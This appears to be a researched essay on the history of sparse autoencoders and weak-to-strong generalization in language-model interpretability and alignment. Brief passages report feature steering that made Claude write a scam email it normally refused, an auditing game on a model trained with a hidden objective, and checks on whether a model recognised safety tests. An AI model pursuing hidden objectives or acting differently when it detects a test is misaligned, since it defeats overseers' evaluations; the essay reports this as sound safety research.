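x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

The dictionary holds n features. Feature i is a direction fᵢ of length 1, and the rows of the matrix M are these directions. The first step measures how active each feature is, after adjusting it by a learned offset b. The second adds up the active features to give x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts M and b to reduce

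loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. The coefficient α sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose green is present at strength 2, so x is (−1, 1.73), and let the offsets be zero and α be 0.1. A dictionary containing the three colour directions gives readings of −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. These reconstruct x perfectly, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. A dictionary with two features for each neuron, one for going up and one for going down, also reconstructs x perfectly, but it needs one feature at 1 and another at 1.73, so its loss is 0.1 × 2.73 = 0.27. The penalty is therefore lower for the dictionary that has a direction for green. Over millions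 of examples, minimising the loss moves random starting directions towards the ones the model uses, without anyone labelling a colour.

The features need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the penalty by using longer features and smaller activities. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate how strongly green is present. If it sets green's activity to a instead of 2, the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.1a, which is lowest at a = 1.95.

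### Sparse coding of images, words and transformers

The vision researchers Bruno Olshausen and David Field published an early version of this idea in 1996. They looked for a dictionary of patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild small patches of photographs. The patterns they found looked like short edges at various angles, much like those that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to. Their method is called sparse coding, and a sparse autoencoder is a simple, fast approximation to it.

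Twenty years later, researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors, lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. A word like "tie" has one meaning in clothing and another in sport. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed that the vector for such a word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its meanings, and that sparse coding can approximately recover those vectors. It used about 2,000 directions shared across words. According to *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017), five of these per word were enough to represent English word senses about as well as a competent non-native speaker would. Subramanian and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors.

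In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied the idea to a transformer, the type of network that modern language models use. They proposed that a token's internal state is a sparse sum of "transformer factors", learned a dictionary of these factors by sparse coding, and interpreted each one by looking at the texts that activated it most. Bricken and colleagues note that the dictionary didn't have more items than the space had dimensions, although superposition calls for more.

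So by 2021 researchers had applied the method to language models, 18 months before Elhage and colleagues published their work on toy networks. They wrote that several interpretability papers had already speculated about superposition, but they added a clear demonstration and a theory of when it happens, and suggested dictionary learning as one way to undo it.

### A year of partial failures

The first answer came three months later from Conjecture, a London start-up. In Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge built artificial data from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct it. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, even with a dictionary several times larger than necessary.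 This was encouraging because nobody knows how many concepts a real model has.

They then tried autoencoders on a small six-layer language model that they had trained themselves, with poor results. Dictionaries of different sizes learned different features, which suggested that the autoencoders hadn't found the true ones. Very tentatively, they estimated that a model whose state had 256 dimensions might hold over 100,000 features. If so, extracting the features of the largest models could cost more than training those models. Sharkey later regretted publishing the 100,000 figure because readers had made too much of it. He suspected that the autoencoders hadn't trained for long enough, and said the team had also scaled the sparsity penalty wrongly. Logan Smith found that mistake while working on the paper he co-wrote with Cunningham and colleagues.

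Anthropic's team spent much of the year on approaches that didn't work. They had hoped to train models without superposition, and produced networks in which only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has one neuron and four equally common concepts to represent, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts that concept's word perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the concepts, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Because training minimizes loss, it favors the polysemantic neuron.

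The team also tried established dictionary learning methods, which overfitted, before settling on the sparse autoencoder. They chose it partly because it could learn from billions of examples, and partly because it's a weak algorithm, no more powerful than a layer of the model, and so less likely to extract information that the model couldn't use. Trenton Bricken, who argued for it inside Anthropic, had commented on a draft of Conjecture's post. He and his colleagues credit Sharkey's group with focusing on the method while Anthropic was still treating it as one of several options.

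### The two papers of autumn 2023

| | Cunningham and colleagues, September | Bricken and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|
| Model studied | Pythia, with 70 and 410 million parameters | One-layer model with 512 neurons |
| Features in the dictionary | Half to eight times the number of dimensions (256 to 4,096 for the smaller model) | 512 to 131,072, mainly 4,096 |
| Data for training the autoencoder | 5 to 50 million internal states | 8 billion internal states |
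| Who judged the features | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | One of the authors, working blind, and Claude |
| Authors | Five, including members of EleutherAI, MATS and Apollo Research | 24, all at Anthropic |
| Funding | Grants from the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, support through MATS, donated computing and OpenAI credits | Anthropic |

Three of the five people who wrote the September paper belonged to EleutherAI, an open research group that had released the Pythia models that year. One of them, Hoagy Cunningham, was also in MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research, supervised the project.

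They scored features with a method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read five passages in which a feature was highly active and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how active the feature would be in ten other passages, half of them chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so a perfect description would get 1 and a useless one about 0. Many scores were modest, such as 0.19 for a feature that GPT-4 described as legal terms and court case references. But on average, features scored higher than single dimensions of the model's state and directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

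Some features also had the expected effects. Removing one that was active on apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next. But the dictionary missed a lot. Replacing the state in one layer of the smaller model with the dictionary's reconstruction raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, from 25 to 40.

Anthropic's evidence was stronger, because people as well as models judged the features. Adam Jermyn rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activity, since many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one sees only the strongest examples. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't even guess what a neuron stood for. Claude also did better on features. Given a description, it could tell which tokens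 a feature made more likely 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in a similar way.

A dictionary could pick up patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's parameters at random and trained a new dictionary on the result. They could make little sense of what it learned, apart from features for single tokens. They also trained a second model from a different random start and found that features had closer counterparts in it (median correlation 0.72) than neurons did (0.46). Neel Nanda, a researcher outside the company, reproduced the main results on another one-layer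 model.

It was less clear whether these features were the model's real concepts. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, including one that responded only when the data encoded ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for that feature, so finding it counts in the method's favour. But if features keep splitting as the dictionary grows, there may be no correct number of them. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

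### Why it took until 2023

A lack of capable or open models can't explain the wait. The smallest model on which sparse autoencoders worked had one layer and 512 neurons, and Anthropic's researchers called it very weak. GPT-2's parameters had been public since 2019, and both Anthropic and Conjecture trained small models of their own. This fits Amodei's remark to Patel that interpretability might have progressed a long way without frontier models.

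Cheaper compute is just as easy to rule out. A training run by Cunningham and colleagues took less than an hour on a single GPU, which would cost under $3 at $3 an hour. Anthropic used far more data, but at about six operations per parameter per example, training its main dictionary would have taken roughly 0.002 petaflop/s-days, compared with 60 for the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT.

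Labelling is a better candidate for the limiting factor, but the result didn't depend on automating it. The most convincing scores at Anthropic came from one person rating 162 features and neurons, which any group could have done in 2019. Automatic labelling did make the work quicker and more thorough. People can't read examples for thousands of features, and OpenAI's automatic scoring method, which appeared only in 2023, after GPT-4, let a small team with free credits compare its features with several alternatives. If the result had needed that method, a frontier model would have been the limiting factor, as the labeller instead of the object of study.

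That leaves new ideas and new people as possible causes. The lag depends on which paper we treat as the start of the idea. Olshausen and Field wrote about images, and the 2016 work concerned word vectors, which have no layers to look inside. Yun's 2021 paper was specific enough for a reader to have tried the method on a language model, so the lag from that paper was about two and a half years. The lag from *Toy Models of Superposition* was one year.

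A good argument for the later date is that researchers acted on the toy networks at once. Conjecture gave them as the reason for its work, and two teams had results within 13 months. Until then, a dictionary of features had been an interesting way to visualise a transformer. The toy networks gave researchers a reason to expect that the model computed with those features, and that the dictionary should be larger than the layer.

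However, the toy networks were so small that anyone could have trained them years earlier, and superposition was already a familiar guess. Until about 2022, the field lacked people who wanted the answer. The word-vector researchers were studying meaning, and few people were trying to take language models apart to make them safe. Those few formed a small circle, and Bricken's team thanked Cunningham, Smith and Olshausen for comments on its paper. In April 2023, *a small update to the sparse coding interim research report* said that the team hadn't had much time for the project since December. Sharkey later guessed that the December post had brought progress forward by between a few days and four months. Such a short estimate suggests that once a handful of people were looking, somebody was going to find the answer.

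The failures of 2022 and 2023 account for the final year. Sharkey's group and Anthropic's both failed at first, then succeeded with more training data and a better-tuned autoencoder. Sharkey's second project also used a larger model than his first, but Anthropic succeeded with a one-layer model, so size was probably not the reason.

The limiting factor was therefore an idea, in the narrow sense of a good reason to apply an old algorithm to language models. It came late because so few people were working on the problem. A team that had built on Yun's paper in this way in 2021 could probably have had the same result a year or more sooner, using GPT-2 and a few GPUs.

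Experiments on small models were cheap, but they did not show that the method would be affordable on large ones. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would need about 20 billion parameters for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, and thought that training it might cost more than training the model itself.

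## Sparse autoencoders on large models: what more compute and better models added

By the end of 2023, sparse autoencoders had worked on small language models, but Bricken and colleagues suspected that they might be too expensive for large ones. Three companies tested this the next year. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was then selling. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-4. For *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind used Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download, and gave away the resulting autoencoders.

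With more compute, researchers trained sparse autoencoders with millions of features, and they used capable models to label those features. The features' usefulness was much less clear. In 2025, simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at several practical tasks, and the Gemma Scope team cut back its sparse autoencoder research.

### Millions of features

Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token. Some features represented more abstract concepts than anything Bricken's team had found in its one-layer model. One responded to errors in code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero. It did so in several programming languages, but did not respond to the same misspelling in English prose. Another responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English,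 Japanese, Russian and other languages, and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

An autoencoder can only find concepts that the model already represents. A one-layer model has no general representation of a bug, so this gain came from studying a better model.

Anthropic's experiment shows the effect of compute clearly because its three autoencoders used the same layer and much the same method. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The largest had about 12 million features that ever became active, and it had roughly an even chance of having a feature for a concept that appears once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion active features. Claude could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

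Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than it took to train Claude. More compute does find more features, but a complete list of a model's concepts is impractical without a more efficient algorithm.

Gemma Scope covered more layers instead. It contains over 400 autoencoders in total, for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of a third, with 27 billion. Each autoencoder was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and together they have more than 30 million features. The project used more than 700 petaflop/s-days of compute, over 20% of what GPT-3's training used. Anthropic's main dictionary of 2023 had needed roughly 0.002 petaflop/s-days. On GPUs that sustain 125 trillion operations a second and cost $3 an hour, the project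 would cost about $400,000. Few university groups could spend that, and Lieberum and colleagues said they released the autoencoders because of the high cost of training them.

The limiting factor for the first large dictionaries was success on small models, which gave companies a reason to spend. Cheaper compute doesn't explain why the work happened in 2024, because prices had little time to fall in the eight months between Anthropic's two papers. Nor does the arrival of large models, since GPT-3 had existed since 2020. Only a company with plenty of chips could act on the small-model results so quickly, and outsiders couldn't have done the same work on Claude or GPT-4 at any price because they had no access to the models' internal activity.

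### Dead features

Training a large dictionary wastes compute on features that stop responding to any input. Anthropic and OpenAI both counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive across 10 million tokens.

| Model studied | Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
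| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as its smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. OpenAI got more live features from a dictionary half the size of Anthropic's largest. This comparison is loose because the two companies studied different models, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also tested their own method directly and found that up to 90% of the features died without their fixes.

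They made two changes to prevent dead features. At the start of training, each feature detected the same direction it added to the reconstruction. During training, an extra term in the loss trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed, so that they could become useful.

OpenAI's team also dropped the sparsity penalty, which reduced green's activity from 2 to 1.95 in the earlier example with three colours. Instead, the team used TopK, a method Makhzani and Frey had published in 2013, which keeps the k highest readings and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and the readings for red, green and blue are −1, 2 and −1, green stays at 2. Gemma Scope used a related rule that gives each feature its own threshold and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

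These gains came from ideas, one of them 11 years old. The ideas improved the autoencoders' efficiency more than the interpretability of their features. People rated features from three of the newer designs as about equally easy to interpret.

The reconstructions were still poor by one sensible measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from erasing the layer's activity entirely. Erasing the activity does so much damage that even a bad reconstruction scores well.

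### Steering a model with its features

To steer a model, researchers hold a feature at a chosen strength while the model writes. When Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activity, Claude wrote that it was the bridge. With a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum, Claude wrote a message asking for $1,000,000, which it normally refused to write. Raising the code error feature made Claude report errors in correct code. Lowering the feature far below zero, on code with a real bug, made Claude give the output that the corrected code would have produced.

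Steering is better evidence than a list of texts that activate a feature, because it shows that the direction affects what the model does. But ten times the normal maximum is far outside the range in which the model usually operates, so a direction could make the model talk about bridges at that strength and do something else at ordinary strength.

A less dramatic experiment avoided this problem because the features were active at their natural strength. The researchers gave Claude an unfinished text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and switched off the active features one at a time. The two features that mattered most in making Claude prefer "sad" to "happy" were one that responded to people who want to be alone and one that responded to sadness. They look like steps in a simple inference.

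*EIS XIII*, a review posted the same month as the Claude paper, complained of cherry-picked demonstrations and said that Anthropic had yet to show that sparse autoencoders were competitive with other tools at finding and fixing problems in models. Templeton and colleagues had tried one alternative. They took a few texts with a concept and a few without it, then subtracted the model's activity on one group from its activity on the other. In most cases they couldn't steer Claude with the resulting direction, even where the autoencoder's feature for the same concept worked. They warned that this result might hold only when examples are scarce.

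### Labels written by a stronger model

A dictionary of a million features isn't much use until someone knows what the features stand for. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to label them all.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had already automated the labelling of neurons, using the method that Cunningham and colleagues then borrowed for features. GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the labels, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. No short label fits a polysemantic neuron, but sparse autoencoders produce features that are easier to label. When Claude 3 Opus labelled 100 random features and 100 random neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, its labels predicted the features' activity significantly better than the neurons'.

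Model ability was probably the limiting factor for automatic labelling, since the neuron paper came out in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 became public. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote labels that scored higher on average, although people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. The company expected the method to improve as models did, and saw it as part of its plan to automate alignment research.

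Labelling features no longer required a frontier model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, at about $200 per million features. At that rate, labelling all the live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary would cost about $2,400. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes a label, tests it on new text and revises it, repeating the cycle for four rounds in total. This costs about 34 times as much as a single attempt, or $0.006 per feature with a cheap model and less than $0.13 with a frontier one.

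Checking a label can cost far more than writing it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) puts the cost at about $3,600 for 100,000 features when Llama 70B has to predict each feature's activity from its label. At that rate, 12 million features would cost over $400,000. Paulo and colleagues cut the cost by setting an easier task, which is to use the label to pick out which of several texts activate the feature.

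Labels written by a language model can be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even GPT-4's most confident labels for neurons had high error rates. Gao and colleagues describe a neuron that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because it covered every case in which the neuron was active, but it also covered many in which the neuron was inactive. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

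### Simple probes did better

Detecting a concept with a linear probe takes little compute. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, then fit a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state to separate the two groups. This requires labelled examples but no dictionary.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a post comparing such probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. They had hoped that a detector built from a few clear concepts would cope better with unfamiliar prompts than one free to use any pattern in the activity. The detector built from concepts did worse, and one of the researchers later described the gap as major. The team said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for the time being. Seven of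 the eight people who signed the post had helped to make Gemma Scope, so they had reason to want a different result.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes under difficult conditions where features seemed likely to help. Probes built on sparse autoencoders did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. The autoencoders also looked promising for finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simple alternatives gave similar results.

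Sparse autoencoders also weren't competitive at steering models or detecting concepts in *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues that used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Asking for a concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that changed their internal activity. The best way to detect a concept was to subtract the average activity without it from the average activity with it. A very similar method had failed at Anthropic, so its success here supports Templeton's warning about scarce examples. Someone who can collect enough examples of a concept probably doesn't need a sparse autoencoder to find it.

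Other researchers questioned whether the features were real. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied autoencoders to Pythia models of many sizes and to untrained copies with random parameters. In many settings, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores for interpretability and reconstruction. Bricken's team had tried a shuffled model in 2023 and found little they could understand except features for single tokens. The two results may be compatible, because a random network still carries information about which token it received, and a feature for one token is easy to label. If so, the problem is mainly with the scoring methods, which give trivial features scores as high as interesting ones.

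*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. In a similar exercise in 2022, Conjecture's autoencoders recovered almost all the true features, so success presumably depends a great deal on how the data is constructed. Nobody knows which artificial data best resembles a language model's activations.

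### The case for the defence

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought that DeepMind had drawn the wrong conclusion from its probes. He argued that the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, so even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better detector. Another reader of the post added that an autoencoder loses some of the information in the model's activity, so a probe built on it starts at a disadvantage.

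One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probes were only part of the reason for the decision. Several other attempts to use autoencoders had also failed, including one to make a model forget information, and most of the successes seemed contrived. If the method worked as well as people had hoped, good uses for it should have been easier to find. This argument is stronger than any single experiment, though it depends on the team having tried the right tasks.

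The two sides agreed that sparse autoencoders can suggest hypotheses. Someone has to think of a concept before building a probe for it, while a dictionary may contain concepts nobody thought to look for. Marks estimated that such discoveries make up only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He was more interested in cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it.

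Marks's example was a classifier that read people's biographies and had learned to rely on their gender. He and his colleagues removed the features that looked related to gender, without using any examples labelled for gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but still believed the approach could work where no such shortcut exists.

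Sparse autoencoders also seemed useful for auditing when Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. But semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, proved a good substitute. Developers are the people most likely to audit a model, and they can use this substitute because they own the training data and can search it.

Marks also conceded that many people had wanted sparse autoencoders to lead to a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts, and he thought they should now be less optimistic. He had always treated the method as a kind of sophisticated clustering, for which a rough picture was good enough. The 2025 results are much stronger evidence against the ambitious goal than against this modest one. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the tests under difficult conditions, likewise said that better versions might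 be possible but denied that the current ones were great.

### From features to computations

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has a similar structure but learns to predict the output of part of a layer from its input, so its features approximate a step of the computation. Templeton and colleagues also suspected that large models spread single features across several layers, which neither tool handles well. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of many later ones.

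In March 2025 Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku to draw attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single prompt and shows which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, as in the earlier experiment on John's feelings but with many more steps. The full graphs are very large, so researchers prune the weak links and group related features by hand. One participant in the discussion of DeepMind's results welcomed this approach because the researchers no longer claimed to have found the model's "true basis" and aimed for a useful approximation instead.

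New ideas were the limiting factor for this step. Capable models, compute and automatic labels were all available by 2024, when Gemma Scope included one set of transcoders. The new tools addressed particular faults in the old ones, which researchers could see only after building large dictionaries. The compute-intensive work of 2024 therefore made the ideas of 2025 possible, even where its features turned out to be of little practical use.

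Developers still use sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes using their features to investigate whether the model recognised safety tests as tests. A developer doesn't know in advance how a model might represent that it is being tested, so this is the kind of exploratory use that both sides had defended. Google also returned to the field despite its team's announcement. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, with autoencoders and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Outsiders can now study these models without paying to train the tools, but they still have no agreed way to tell whether the model really uses a given feature.

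## Weak-to-strong generalization

Interpretability researchers look for a model's knowledge in its internal activity. Another way to reach that knowledge is to train the model on labels that are worse than the answers it could give, and hope that its answers end up better than the labels. When a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels does better than the weaker model, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that this happens on many tasks.

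Burns and colleagues at OpenAI were worried about the limits of RLHF. If a future model writes a million lines of complicated code, no labeller will know whether it's safe to run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people give better labels. Burns and colleagues instead asked how well a model could perform if the labels stayed poor. They had some reason for hope, because a model that can write such code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether it does what the user wanted. The labels would then only have to indicate which question the model should answer.

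### A small model in place of the human

Nobody has a superhuman model to run this experiment on, so Burns and colleagues moved everything down a level. A small model plays the human and a large model plays the superhuman AI:

1. They fine-tune the small model, called the weak supervisor, on half of a dataset with its true labels. The supervisor then labels the other half, with some mistakes.
2. They fine-tune the large model, called the student, on the supervisor's labels.
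3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, meaning the best they could expect from the student.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 (100%) if it reaches the ceiling.

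In one of their side experiments, on recognising objects in photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image model from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. The student used a newer image model, which reached 74.9% when trained on true labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. Its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model. A weaker student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was about 58% because it reached only 63.7% with true labels.

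### Results on language, chess and chatbot preferences

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest, GPT-4 itself, was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues' "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model from this family with ability comparable to GPT-2's, not GPT-2 itself.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested models on three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third, and the closest to alignment practice, was predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred.

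| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped most | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | About 50% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | An extra term in the loss, described below | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size | Clear gains, mainly for large students |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the replies as plain text | 10 to 20 points more |

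Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, even though plain fine-tuning only trains them to copy. As students got larger, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose on the language datasets but fell in chess. This difference matters for superhuman models because the chess results got worse as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

The remedy for chess was to bridge the gap between the small and large models with intermediate ones. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. Alignment researchers had proposed this kind of bootstrapping for years as a way to align each generation of AI with the help of the last. Bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language datasets and none on the ChatGPT preference data.

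The poor result on preferences is the most worrying, because a reward model is what a developer would want to train this way. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that the best method for language tasks "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

### Training a student to disagree

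Their best method, the confidence loss, gives the student some credit for trusting its own answer. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of "yes" and w the supervisor's. Let h be the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is smallest when its two probabilities match, and α sets how much the student's own answer counts. Because of how cross-entropy works, this is the same as ordinary training towards a blended target:

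target = (1 − α) × w + α × h

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3, which would change its answer to "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student becomes slightly less confident but still answers "yes". If the student had also been leaning towards "no", h would be 0 and the target would be 0.075, so agreeing with the supervisor would make the student more certain.

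α begins at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. This presumably gives the student time to learn from the supervisor which question to answer before its own answers count for much. The researchers also set the rounding threshold so that half the student's answers in each batch counted as "yes". This matched their datasets, which had equal numbers of each answer, but it's hard to do for tasks with many possible answers.

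With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. As intended, the students also agreed with their supervisors less often, mostly on questions the supervisors had got wrong.

The confidence loss reinforces a student model's confident predictions whether they are right or wrong, so it can only help if the student's initial predictions are mostly more accurate than the supervisor's labels. That is more likely when the student is much more capable than the supervisor. For smaller students, training with the loss worked slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

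The 80% is more impressive because the researchers didn't use GPT-4 or about half of the language datasets when developing their methods, so they couldn't have tuned the loss to those cases. However, the largest models already did well on many of these tasks after seeing just five correctly labelled examples in a prompt, so much of the knowledge was easy to elicit.

### Which results need a large model

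Burns and colleagues write that researchers can study weak-to-strong generalization with any pair of weak and strong models, without "access to expensive state-of-the-art models". The evidence supports this for the basic effect, in which a student outperforms its weaker supervisor. EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. On four others, every model was already almost perfect.

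The image experiment needed even less, since AlexNet and both students were much smaller than GPT-2 and the newest dated from 2021. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiment on Anthropic's harmlessness data with GPT-2 and Pythia models, some with as few as 70 million parameters. They found that the same student did better with a more capable supervisor, as Burns and colleagues had found on the language datasets.

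EleutherAI found that the confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the differences were small. If the loss made no difference on a typical dataset, chance would still produce a result this favourable about 14% of the time by one statistical test and 8% by another. EleutherAI also tried several ideas of its own, such as dropping doubtful labels and having the student relabel its training data, but none gave a consistent improvement.

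This is consistent with OpenAI's result. EleutherAI's student had about 250 times as much training compute as its supervisor, according to EleutherAI's rough formula, in which compute grows with the square of a model's size. OpenAI's charts show little benefit from the confidence loss for a compute gap of that size. A researcher without very large models could have discovered weak-to-strong generalization and invented the confidence loss, but would have had little reason to think the loss was important.

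OpenAI's researchers were nearly in that position themselves. They first saw promising results with the loss in quick experiments that trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen model. They chose the loss's settings on smaller models but needed GPT-4 to find out how well it worked.

### When a student should outdo its teacher

The effect seems odd because training pushes the student to match its supervisor, and a perfect match would give a PGR of zero. The student can outperform its supervisor only where the two differ. Several theory papers have tried to explain when those differences help.

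Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. They proved that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels.

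Suppose the true answer to four questions is always 5, the supervisor's labels are 7, 5, 7 and 5, and the student can only give the same answer to all four. The supervisor's mean squared error is (4 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2. The student's best fit to the labels is 6, which has an error of 1. The misfit is also 1, because 6 is one away from every label, so the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit. If every label had been 7, the student would have matched them perfectly, with no misfit and no gain, because fitting a single answer removes only the part of the supervisor's error that varies between questions.

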